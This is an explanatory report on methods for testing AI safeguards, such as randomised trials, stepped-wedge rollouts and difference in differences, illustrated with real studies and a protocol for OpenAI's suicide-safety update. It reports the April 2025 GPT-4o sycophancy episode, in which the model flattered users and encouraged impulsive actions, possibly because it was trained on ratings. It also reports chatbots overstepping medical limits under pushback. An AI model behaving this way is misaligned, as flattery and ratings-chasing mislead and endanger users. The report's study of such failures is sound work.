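The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a larger trial that included two real safeguards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Their wellbeing was no better than the control group's.

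A filter screened every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any reply flagged as harmful with a newly generated one. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one of these replies.

This filter was on for everyone, so the trial didn't test it. The figure of 22 is an estimate of how many people the filter protected from a bad reply. Like a result from shadow running, it leaves out the bad replies the filter missed and what people would have done with the advice. The high rate of advice-following suggests that some would have acted on it, but that rate is self-reported.

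Switching the filter off for a random half of the participants would have tested it, but with very little chance of detecting an effect. About 7% of participants in each group got noticeably worse on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire. If everyone who saw a harmful reply got worse because of it, the rate without the filter would be about 8%. By the formula above, a trial would need nearly 12,000 people per group to detect that difference. It would need far more under a more realistic assumption about how often one bad reply does lasting damage.

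The other safeguard was a prompt instructing the model to put safety first. The researchers did randomise this one, giving half the people who discussed a problem the safety prompt and the other half a minimal version. The prompt made no clear difference to how often the model produced harmful advice, and Luettgau and colleagues conclude that prompting has limited impact on safety. The evidence for that is thin, because harmful advice affected only 22 people. Even if they had split 15 to 7 in the prompt's favour, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time. Since the filter removed the worst replies from both groups, the trial also can't show how the prompt would affect people's wellbeing in a product without a filter.

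The trial's design is still a good model for testing safeguards. The researchers assigned a separate group to each combination of the safety prompt and two other features. They could then estimate each feature's effect using everyone who discussed a problem, about 1,000 people with the feature and 1,000 without it. A developer could test three safeguards this way with the same number of people needed to test one.

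### When the control group uses AI anyway

In a drug trial, the control group usually can't get hold of the drug. In an AI trial, a participant can open another browser tab. This is called contamination, and it makes AI look less effective than it is. If using AI has about the same effect on everyone, and assignment matters only by changing who uses it, then:

measured effect = true effect × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

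Suppose AI raises success by 20 percentage points, and everyone in the AI group uses it, but so do 40% of the controls. The trial will show a gain of 12 points, and detecting that gain will take about 2.8 times as many people as detecting the full 20.

Active Site took good precautions against AI use in its internet group. Participants worked on laptops and phones that the study provided, and the team blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in the group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. Paskov and colleagues list other remedies, including letting participants admit at the end, without penalty, that they broke the rules. People can also pass on what they learned from a chatbot to a friend in the control group, which is a form of interference. Keeping the groups apart, or randomising whole classes or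 offices, reduces it.

Dropping participants who broke the rules can undo the randomisation, since the people who cheat may be the ones who were most stuck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that the main analysis keep all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this in a trial of a wellbeing app, counting every participant, however little they had used it.

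The result can depend on which participants are counted. On one Active Site task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The second comparison is weaker evidence despite its lower P value, because attendance came after random assignment and AI may have influenced who kept turning up.

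In a trial of a safeguard, contamination can instead come from participants who try another company's chatbot after theirs refuses a request. If the researchers block other chatbots, they estimate the safeguard's effect when people have no alternative, whereas leaving them available gives an estimate closer to its effect in deployment. Either effect is reasonable to estimate, but a developer who blocks other chatbots shouldn't report the result as the effect in deployment.

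### Updates, tasks and volunteers

The AI system can change while a trial is running. Active Site gave its AI group two new models partway through, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the latter only four days before the end. Everyone in the group got each new model at the same time, so the comparison stayed fair, but the result applies to a changing set of models rather than any one of them. Unannounced changes are worse because they can hide a safeguard's effect. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that "the same exact model" had begun to refuse more requests. If that happened during a safeguard trial, both groups might end up with similar protection, and the safeguard under test would look useless. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the version, as the advice trial did with a dated release of GPT-4o. However, the model may then be out of date by the time the results appear,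 since trials are slow and expensive compared with model releases.

The tasks are usually artificial, too. The ChatGPT trial asked people to talk for at least five minutes a day, often about a set topic, which is unlike choosing to open a chatbot late at night. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Researchers also have to pick one route to a harmful goal, and finding no benefit on that route doesn't rule out a benefit on others. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that performance on a safe stand-in task explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. A stand-in that barely met that threshold would be better than guessing but would leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

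Volunteers may differ from the people a safeguard is for. Nobody can recruit real bioterrorists, and 81% of Active Site's participants were undergraduates. The advice trial's sample broadly matched the British population, but a sample matched on age and sex includes few people at high risk. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users a week applied to this sample, only three or four of the 2,302 participants would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The researchers avoided studying people in crisis, for ethical and safety reasons. We can learn a good deal about ordinary users from a trial like this, but almost nothing about the people OpenAI's October 2025 update was meant to protect.

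### How strong the evidence should be

*Principles and Guidelines* sets out 33 recommendations for AI trials. These include registering plans in advance, choosing a single main outcome, fixing the model version, tracking what participants actually use and looking for harms in every group. The framework is about access to AI, but most of it applies to safeguards with little change. Its developers say it still needs expert review and pilot testing, and that nobody has yet checked whether following it improves research.

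The guidelines' most demanding recommendation is a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05. The reasons given are that early studies in a young field set precedents and that researchers can analyse their data in many ways until something looks significant. A looser threshold is allowed for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. The Oxford finding that chatbot users were worse at naming medical conditions meets the stricter threshold (P < 0.001), but Active Site's result for growing cells doesn't, even among the people who attended nearly every session.

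Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, consider missing a real danger worse than a false alarm in a trial of dangerous capabilities, so they would keep the threshold at 0.05 and raise the power to at least 95%. The two proposals require almost the same number of people. The table shows the number needed to detect the effect of a filter that cuts completion from 6.6% to 3.3%.

| Threshold | Power | People per group |
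|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 670 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 1,140 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 1,120 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 1,700 |

Which proposal is better depends on the claim. A claim that a safeguard reduces harm favours the stricter threshold, because if the claim is false and people believe it, they will rely on something that doesn't work. If a developer instead says that a new model is safe enough to release without the safeguard, the dangerous mistake is to overlook a real increase in harm. High power makes that mistake less likely, but the developer should also have to show that any increase is smaller than a limit set before the trial began.

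## How would a randomised trial of a safeguard in a live product be run?

Trials with recruited volunteers include few people in crisis, but a popular chatbot has many among its ordinary users. A company could randomly assign these people to a version with or without a new safeguard and then find out what happened to them.

No company appears to have published a trial that randomised a safeguard in a general-purpose chatbot among its ordinary users and measured harm, though some may have run one privately. The closest precedent is a 2017 trial on a mental-health app. Other useful examples come from Reddit and from a hospital system that sent its staff fake phishing emails.

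### A protocol for the October 2025 update

Suppose OpenAI had run a trial of its October 2025 update before releasing it to everyone. The table sets out one possible protocol.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults with an account, when a detector first flags a message of theirs for signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Assignment | A computer picks one of two versions with equal probability, before the model replies to the flagged message |
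| Updated group | The October version, in this conversation and all later ones |
| Comparison group | The August version, in this conversation and all later ones |
| Both groups | Every protection already in place, including crisis-line referrals |
| Follow-up | 90 days from the flag, including for people who stop using ChatGPT |
| Main outcome | Contact with a crisis service, doctor or therapist within 30 days |
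| Other outcomes | Reply quality, suicidal thoughts, and self-harm that leads to hospital treatment or death |
| Stopping rules | An independent board compares self-harm in the two groups at preset times and stops the trial if one version is clearly worse |

The trial includes only flagged users because most users have nothing to gain from the update. OpenAI estimates that only about one user in 670 shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If OpenAI randomised and compared all its users, the other 669 would dilute almost any effect until it was too small to detect.

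Each account then stays in the group it was assigned to. If each conversation were randomised separately, the same person would get both versions, and nobody could tell which one had affected what they did a month later.

The stopping rules must account for the board checking the results more than once. If it checked five times at even intervals and stopped whenever P fell below 0.05, it would stop about 14% of trials in which the two versions were equally good. A common remedy is to require much stronger evidence, such as P below 0.001, before stopping a trial early because a treatment seems to work. The board might accept weaker evidence of harm, since people could die while it waits for certainty. But a false alarm could also harm people by delaying an update that protects them.

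OpenAI should also publish the protocol before collecting any data. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) recommends this for all trials of deployed AI systems. It also recommends running a small pilot first. Here, the pilot could check that the detector works fast enough and that people keep the same version when they switch from a phone to a laptop, but it would be too small to show whether the update works.

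### The Koko trial

Koko was an app where people posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see things differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) used the app to test a way of getting people in crisis to use the services they had been referred to.

The app randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two groups as they signed up. During the study, its classifiers and human moderators flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis. All 1,580 got a list of crisis services. The app then asked people in the treatment group how likely they were to use the list. If they said they were unlikely to, the app asked what was stopping them and tried to address the worry. For example, it told people who feared that a call would bring the police that this happens in fewer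 than 1% of cases.

The app followed up several hours later, but only 41.3% of the flagged users answered. Among those who did, 48.9% of the treatment group said they had used one of the services, compared with 39.8% of the control group. If we count everyone who was flagged and assume that those who didn't answer used none of the services, the figures are 20.5% and 16.1%, a difference of 4.4 percentage points with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 8.2.

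This is decent evidence that a short automated exchange can affect what people in crisis do, but the result depends on the people who didn't answer. If 20% of them in the treatment group and 27% in the control group had got help, the two groups would have done equally well. Nothing in the data suggests such a gap, and Jaroszewski and colleagues got nearly identical results when they filled in the missing answers statistically. But that method can only use what the app recorded, and the app didn't ask for age or gender. People whom the app had just encouraged to seek help may also have been more inclined to say they had done so. One of the researchers was a co-founder of Koko.

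Koko randomised people at sign-up, because its existing software worked that way, and analysed only those it later flagged. Dropping people after random assignment is usually risky, but it was fair here because the two versions of the app were identical until a user was flagged. OpenAI couldn't do the same with a new model that answered every message from the first day. The new model might calm some people before they wrote anything the detector would flag, and the flagged users in the two groups would then not be comparable.

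The trial also depends on how quickly the detector works and how many of the people in crisis it finds. Koko's classifiers took 44 milliseconds on average, fast enough to assign someone before a chatbot replies, while the human moderators who checked uncertain cases took over a minute. In testing, about 90% of the posts that the classifiers flagged did suggest a crisis, but the classifiers caught only 64% of such posts. A trial that relied on a similar detector would miss about a third of the people it was meant to study, and these may be people who express their distress less openly.

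### Outcomes, from replies to self-harm

The table ranks possible outcomes for the ChatGPT trial, from the easiest to measure to the closest to the harm.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reply quality | Graders score conversations after the flag | Better replies may not change what people do |
| Clicks on a crisis-line link | Product logs | A click isn't a call, and some people call without clicking |
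| Getting help from a person | Follow-up survey, or records of services | Many people won't answer the survey |
| Suicidal thoughts | Repeated short surveys | The surveys may affect people too |
| Self-harm events | Hospital diagnoses and death records | Rare, and hard to link to a chatbot account |

Researchers can already score chatbot replies. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, uses a language model to judge how much danger the user is in, whether the chatbot recognises the danger, and how it responds. Experts reviewed the scoring rules.

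Graders should read whole conversations, not just the first reply. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, the rate at which chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points.

If researchers grade whole conversations, a version of the chatbot that drives people away after one message could have fewer bad replies per user simply because it gave fewer replies. Researchers should therefore also report how many people in each group stopped using the chatbot, and find out what happened to them.

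Suicidal thoughts are closer to the harm than replies are, and researchers can track them with brief questions sent to people's phones. Any trial that does this needs a plan for responding to alarming answers. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, developed a tool for such studies that encourages participants to use crisis services. If researchers help people in both groups, the comparison is still fair, but the update may appear to make less difference than it would without the surveys.

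Researchers can count self-harm using medical records. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* is the protocol for an American trial in which researchers use health records to identify outpatients at risk of attempting suicide, then randomly assign them to usual care or to an offer of one of two prevention programmes. They then look for suicide attempts in death records and in diagnoses of self-inflicted injury. They don't need anyone to answer a survey, but they will miss attempts that nobody treated.

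A health system already has its patients' records, but OpenAI would need permission to connect a ChatGPT account to a hospital file. Asking a large panel of users in advance would be better than asking people after they've been flagged, because by then the version of the safeguard they got might influence whether they agree. Even then, people who agree to share their medical records may differ from those who don't, so the result might not apply to everyone.

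The protocol uses contact with human help as its main outcome because suicide attempts are so rare that measuring an effect on them would require a very large trial. This is a compromise, since help-seeking is a surrogate and a person can call a crisis line and attempt suicide the next day. Wilder and Zhou say that researchers who use a convenient measure should explain what evidence connects it to people's welfare. OpenAI would have to do that for help-seeking, and it should also count self-harm events in case the update greatly increases them.

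### Good conversations on Reddit

A field experiment on Reddit shows why it matters to measure behaviour as well as conversations. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI chatbot makes people less abusive online. It is a rare randomised test of a chatbot among people using a live platform for their own purposes, though the chatbot was not a safeguard against harm from AI.

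The researchers worked with moderators of seven large Reddit communities. They invited people whose comments had been removed and rated toxic by a classifier, and about 12% agreed to take part. They randomly assigned the 893 participants to a control group with no chatbot or to one of several chatbots. Some chatbots told stories or appealed to the community's rules, while others encouraged people to reflect on their online behaviour.

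In the four weeks after a person's comment was removed, none of the chatbots had a statistically significant effect on how toxic that person's comments were or on whether moderators removed any more of them. Many of the conversations still went well. In the second round of the experiment, after the researchers had made the chatbots less preachy, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and only 11% included hostility. Some people thanked the chatbot or said they would try to do better.

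The experiment could have missed a modest improvement, because it divided 893 people among seven groups over the two rounds, or about 128 per group. Its results also apply only to the minority who were willing to talk. Still, someone who graded only the transcripts might have judged the second set of chatbots a success. Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations may have been those who rarely posted toxic comments anyway. They found that people with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot.

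### The sycophancy episode

In the Reddit experiment, good conversations didn't lead to a detectable change in behaviour. A badly chosen outcome measure can cause a worse problem by making a harmful change look like an improvement. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

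OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, and released the update.

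The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and how much people use the product. These are reasonable measures of whether users like a model, but not of users' wellbeing, because people often like being flattered. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it doesn't solve this problem. A larger test would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked the update, and probably more confidence in the wrong decision.

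OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback to help train the model. It thinks this new training signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have contributed to the sycophancy, along with other changes. If so, the A/B test partly measured whether training had taught the model to get good ratings.

Thumbs-up ratings could mislead in the suicide trial too. When Koko asked reluctant users why they wouldn't contact a crisis service, the most common answer (53.1%) was that they just wanted to chat. These users may well prefer a chatbot that keeps talking over one that refers them elsewhere. If OpenAI judged the update by ratings, it might reject a version that got more people to call for help.

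The expert testers' doubts were a reason to measure sycophancy before the release. The episode doesn't prove that such testers are usually right, since we rarely hear about doubts that turn out to be unfounded. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over problems like sycophancy even when its A/B tests look good.

### Comparing everyone as assigned

The main analysis should keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, an approach statisticians call intention to treat. A trial of phishing training shows what this approach protects against.

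Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones, and anyone who clicks gets a short lesson on how to spot them. Most earlier studies, many of them in laboratories, had found that this training works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

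The hospital system randomly assigned its staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Over eight monthly campaigns of fake emails in 2023, the trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The difference was statistically significant (odds ratio 0.905, interval 0.863 to 0.950) but far too small to solve the problem. More than half of all staff clicked at least once during the study.

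The control group was essential because click rates varied so much between emails. Under 2% of people clicked on an email about resetting an Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about a new vacation policy. If the hospital had trained everyone and sent the vacation email first and the password email last, clicks would have fallen sharply even if the training had no effect.

The effect was small partly because most people barely looked at the lessons. Over half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Judging the training by those who finished could mislead, because people who finish a security quiz may be more careful to begin with. Among staff assigned to an interactive lesson, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who hadn't. Among staff assigned to a static web page,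 the odds of clicking were 18.5% higher for each additional lesson completed, which makes the training look harmful, but people could complete several lessons only if they kept clicking on fake emails.

Ho and colleagues argue that the interactive lessons probably taught people something, because completing a static page at least once brought no similar benefit. That is possible, but people who finish a quiz may differ from those who click a button at the end of a page. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. It also shows an employer what to expect from giving this training to its actual staff, most of whom won't read it.

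The study also found no relationship between how recently staff had taken their annual security course and how often they clicked on the fake emails. This result is weaker because nobody randomised when staff took the course. Even in the randomised part of the study, a click on a fake email was only a surrogate for a real break-in.

In the suicide trial, researchers most need to count the people who leave. If the updated model repeatedly refers someone to a crisis line and she closes her account in frustration, she still belongs to the group assigned to that model, and the researchers should try to find out whether she came to harm.

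### Graders who don't know the group

Graders should not know which version a user had, because knowing may lead them to judge the outcome more kindly or more harshly. *SAFETY NUDGES* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work with an AI grader. The study tested a browser extension that warns people when a chatbot seems to be flattering them, inventing facts or sounding too sure of itself.

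The study's 45 participants used ChatGPT or Claude as usual for two weeks, with no randomised control group. In the first week the extension assessed the chatbot's replies but hid its warnings, and in the second week it showed them. A language model then checked what people wrote after each flagged reply for direct scrutiny, such as asking for a source or challenging a claim. It was not told which week each message came from. Such scrutiny followed 8.7% of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, and the change across participants was not statistically significant (p = 0.32).

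The participants' own impressions were much more favourable, with 44 of the 45 agreeing that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But they knew which week had the warnings, and the researchers paid them partly for giving feedback on those warnings. The tool may also have had a side effect. Participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, and some said they felt more comfortable trusting replies that the tool hadn't flagged. However, everyone saw the warnings in the second week, so anything else that differed between the weeks could explain these changes.

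Hiding the group from the graders is harder in the suicide trial, because two versions of a model may have recognisably different styles. The researchers can remove dates and version names and mix the transcripts. They can also ask the graders to guess the version afterwards, to check whether the blinding worked. The group is much easier to hide from people who classify hospital records, since they never see a conversation.

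### When one user's safeguard affects another

So far we have assumed no interference, meaning that the model one user has doesn't affect other users' outcomes. If people with the updated model pass its advice on to friends who have the old one, the update will look less useful than it is.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis line can answer 100 calls a night. With the old model, 100 of a chatbot's users call each night, and all of them get through. The update doubles the rate at which people call. In a trial that gives it to half the users, the updated group makes 100 calls and the other group makes 50. The line can answer only two-thirds of these calls, so about 67 people in the updated group and 33 in the other group get through. The update seems to have doubled the number of people who get help. But if the company gives it to everyone,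 200 people will call and 100 will get through, the same number as before the update.

The trial went wrong because the updated group took places from the comparison group. What the company needs to know is the effect of releasing the update to everyone:

E[Y(everyone has it)] − E[Y(nobody has it)]

To estimate this, researchers can randomise whole groups of people who affect one another, such as schools, employers or regions. Wilder and Zhou also recommend this when a system serves a whole organisation and can't easily be limited to some members. The right choice of group depends on how the interference occurs. Randomising schools would limit interference from advice passed between classmates, but not from an overloaded crisis line that serves all the schools in the area. For that, researchers would have to randomise the areas that different crisis lines serve.

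Randomising groups takes more people, because members of the same group tend to have similar outcomes and so each one adds less information. For groups of equal size, the number of people needed goes up by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in each group, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of people in the same group. The correlation is 0 if people in the same group are no more alike than people in different groups, and 1 if everyone in a group has the same outcome. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. A trial that would need 10,000 users if it randomised them individually would need 19,800 if it randomised groups, or 396 groups of 50.

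Even a correlation of 0.02 nearly doubles the required size of the trial, and the increase is greater when groups are large. With 5,000 people per group, the trial must be about 101 times as large. A group of any size provides no more information than 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 50. A company with hundreds of millions of users in 20 regions may therefore have a rather small trial, and should look for more regions before more users.

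### Alternating over time

A company can switch the safeguard on for everyone on randomly chosen days or weeks and off the rest of the time, instead of dividing people into groups. This deals with the problem of the crowded crisis line, because all callers have the same version at any given time. Random order is safer than strict alternation, which might line up with another cycle, such as paydays.

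The method only works if the effects fade quickly. It could show whether a safeguard makes people abandon conversations or leaves callers waiting longer on a crisis line, but not whether the October update prevents suicide attempts over 90 days, because someone who attempted suicide in March might have used both versions several times since January. Leaving out data from the first few hours after each switch can remove short-lived carry-over, but not effects that last for months.

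The Safety Nudges study switched between warnings and no warnings only once, and in the same direction for everyone. Showing the warnings to a randomly chosen half of the participants in the first week and to the other half in the second would have separated the effect of the warnings from whatever else changed between the weeks. But people who learned to notice flattery in the first week would probably have kept noticing it in the second, so a separate control group would have been better still.

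### Releasing in random order

A company that plans to give everyone the safeguard anyway can release it to one group at a time, in random order. Statisticians call this a stepped-wedge design, because of the staircase shape it makes in a table:

| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | On | On | On | On |
| B | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| C | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
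| D | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

In months 2 to 4, some regions have the safeguard and others don't yet, so researchers can compare them at the same point in time. The analysis has to account for the month as well as the region, because most of the "on" months come later. If distress rises towards the exam season, simply comparing all the "on" months with all the "off" months would make the safeguard look worse than it is. Four regions would be far too few in practice, because one unusual region could decide the result.

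This design is practical because companies often release updates in stages already, but the stages have to be long enough for the outcome to appear. OpenAI rolled out its April 2025 update over two days. Had it chosen the order at random, it might have detected a difference in complaints between people who got the update on Thursday and those who got it on Friday. To detect a difference in suicide attempts over 90 days, it would have had to withhold the update from some users for at least that long.

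## What can be learned from releases that nobody randomised?

Companies rarely randomise the release of a safeguard. They usually switch it on for everybody and compare the figures from before and after. This costs little and involves real users, but other changes around the release date can also affect the figures. Researchers have better designs for such data, each of which replaces random assignment with an assumption they can partly check but never prove.

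### Before and after

Several things besides the October 2025 update could have contributed to OpenAI's estimated 65% drop in bad replies about suicide.

Some of these were other safeguards. Besides rerouting sensitive conversations, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and reminded people to take breaks during long sessions. In late September, days before the update, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI had started testing the rerouting (quoted in Willison, 2025).

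The users change as well. For example, many students went back to school between August and October. If the people writing about suicide in October sent messages that were easier to answer well, the failure rate would have fallen even if the model had not changed.

Companies also tend to act when a problem is at its worst. Problems often ease by themselves after that point, so anything a company does then will look effective.

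Finally, the grader may change. Suppose 20% of a set of replies fail under the old grading instructions and 15% fail under the new ones. A company that switches instructions between its two measurements will report 25% fewer failures even if the replies haven't changed. It can avoid this by using the new instructions to grade stored conversations from before the release.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much, because another update soon follows. By May 2026 OpenAI had added safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, so any figure from that summer reflects both this update and the earlier one.

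### Grok's image restrictions

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The New York Times (2026) reported that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images from December 31 to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before Musk posted examples of his own. X then restricted the feature twice. The research group AI Forensics happened to sample Grok's images before and after the first restriction (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

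| Date | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| December 25 to January 1 | About half of 20,000 sampled images show people in minimal attire |
| January 8 to 9 | X limits Grok's image generation to paying users |
| January 13 to 14 | The share is below 10% |
| January 14 | X announces measures to stop Grok undressing real people |

This is better evidence than most before-and-after comparisons provide. The fall is large, and the outcome is close to the harm, because a public image of this kind is much of the harm to the person in the photograph.

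The cause of the fall is harder to identify. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) dates the second announcement to Wednesday, January 14, so those measures can't explain most of the drop unless X had introduced them earlier without saying so. The limit to paying users might explain it, but it also changed who was using the feature, and paying users may ask for different pictures. The craze might also have faded after two weeks of public condemnation. Daily figures would help separate these explanations, since a craze usually fades over several days while a paywall takes effect at once. Comparing the share of sexualised images among paying users before and after the paywall would also help.

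The figures also cover only what Grok posted on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without subscribing, and AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. Some of the drop may therefore have come from people moving from X to the app or website.

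### A longer series of measurements

With many measurements from before a release, researchers can estimate how the figures would have changed without it. This design is called an interrupted time series, and its key assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 50 bad replies per 100,000 in January, then 46, 42 and 38 in the next three months. The company releases a safeguard at the start of May, and the next four monthly figures are 36, 34, 32 and 30, an average of 33. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have been 34, 30, 26 and 22, an average of 28, so the safeguard seems to have made things worse. A simple before-and-after comparison would make the safeguard look successful, because the average before the release was 44. Wilder and Zhou use a similar example to warn against such comparisons of AI systems.

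The usual model for such data is:

Yₜ = a + bt + cAₜ + dAₜ(t − t₀)

Here Yₜ is the figure in month t, t₀ is the month of the release, and Aₜ is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The number b is the monthly trend before the release, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend. In the example, b is −4, c is +2 and d is +2. Four months is far too short a series to rely on, and this trend couldn't have continued for long anyway, because it would have reached zero bad replies within about a year.

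A sudden jump is usually more convincing than a change in trend. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used this design on posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which many members preferred, and some members complained of stricter guardrails. The mood of the posts had been slowly improving before the release. It changed little at first, but then began to worsen.

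The release may well have caused this, since much of the discussion was about it. But a slow decline could also come from other events in the following months. For example, participants interviewed in the same study came to prefer private forums where they expected less trolling as public interest in AI partners grew. If contented members left the public forum and unhappy ones stayed, the forum's overall mood would worsen even if no individual member became less happy.

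### Groups that get an update at different dates

If some users get a safeguard earlier than others, the later group can show what would have happened without it. For example, a safeguard might reach region A in March and region B in May. Researchers would measure the change in each region from February to April, then subtract region B's change from region A's. This method is called difference in differences.

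| Bad replies per 100,000 | February | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40 | 24 | −16 |
| Region B | 50 | 44 | −6 |
| Difference | | | −10 |

A before-and-after comparison in region A would put the effect at −16, and a comparison of the two regions in April would put it at −20. The method gives −10 because it removes both the change the regions shared and the gap that already existed between them.

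The key assumption is parallel trends, meaning that without the safeguard, region A's rate would have changed by the same amount as region B's. The two can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on whether "the same amount" is absolute or proportional. Region B's rate fell by 6 replies, or 12%. If region A's rate would also have fallen by 12% rather than by 6 replies, the effect is −11.2. Researchers can check whether the regions moved together in earlier months, but that doesn't guarantee that they would have kept doing so. The assumption is especially doubtful if the company chose to introduce the safeguard first where the problem was growing fastest.

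*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) shows how this works with a real AI release, though the tool released wasn't a safeguard. The petition website Change.org gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before people in Australia. The researchers compared the countries over those weeks and found that the tool changed how petitions were written but not how they fared. A test of the tool's writing alone would have missed the second finding. They also built a classifier to check that people with access used the tool, since a study of access can find no effect because nobody used it. Relying on one late country is a weakness, because any unusual event in Australia during those eleven weeks would distort the result.

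When every user gets a change on the same day, researchers sometimes use an earlier year as the comparison. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and abruptly removed erotic role play for users worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks around the removal. The share of posts with a negative tone rose by 11 percentage points, compared with a fall of 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, a difference of 12 points. Posts containing phrases linked to mental-health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%).

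The comparison with 2022 accounts for seasonal changes in mood, but not for other events of February 2023, such as news of the Italian order. The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so the people posting in February may not have been the people posting in January. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. Still, when they read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad, the writers of 60 blamed changes to their Replika. The removal almost certainly upset some people, but whether it harmed the average user is much less clear. The study also didn't measure the benefit to minors.

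### Just above and just below a threshold

Many filters give each message a score and act when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, a message scoring 0.801 gets blocked and a nearly identical one scoring 0.799 doesn't. Comparing what happens after messages just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity, is almost like running a small randomised trial. It assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold, and that people can't control which side they land on.

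Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied it to 412 million Facebook comments that American adults wrote in the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score was above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment, so that people saw it only if they chose to view all comments. If the score was above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the person who wrote it.

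The score didn't decide everything. Users could report a comment that scored below the threshold, and other systems could spare one that scored above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold / jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

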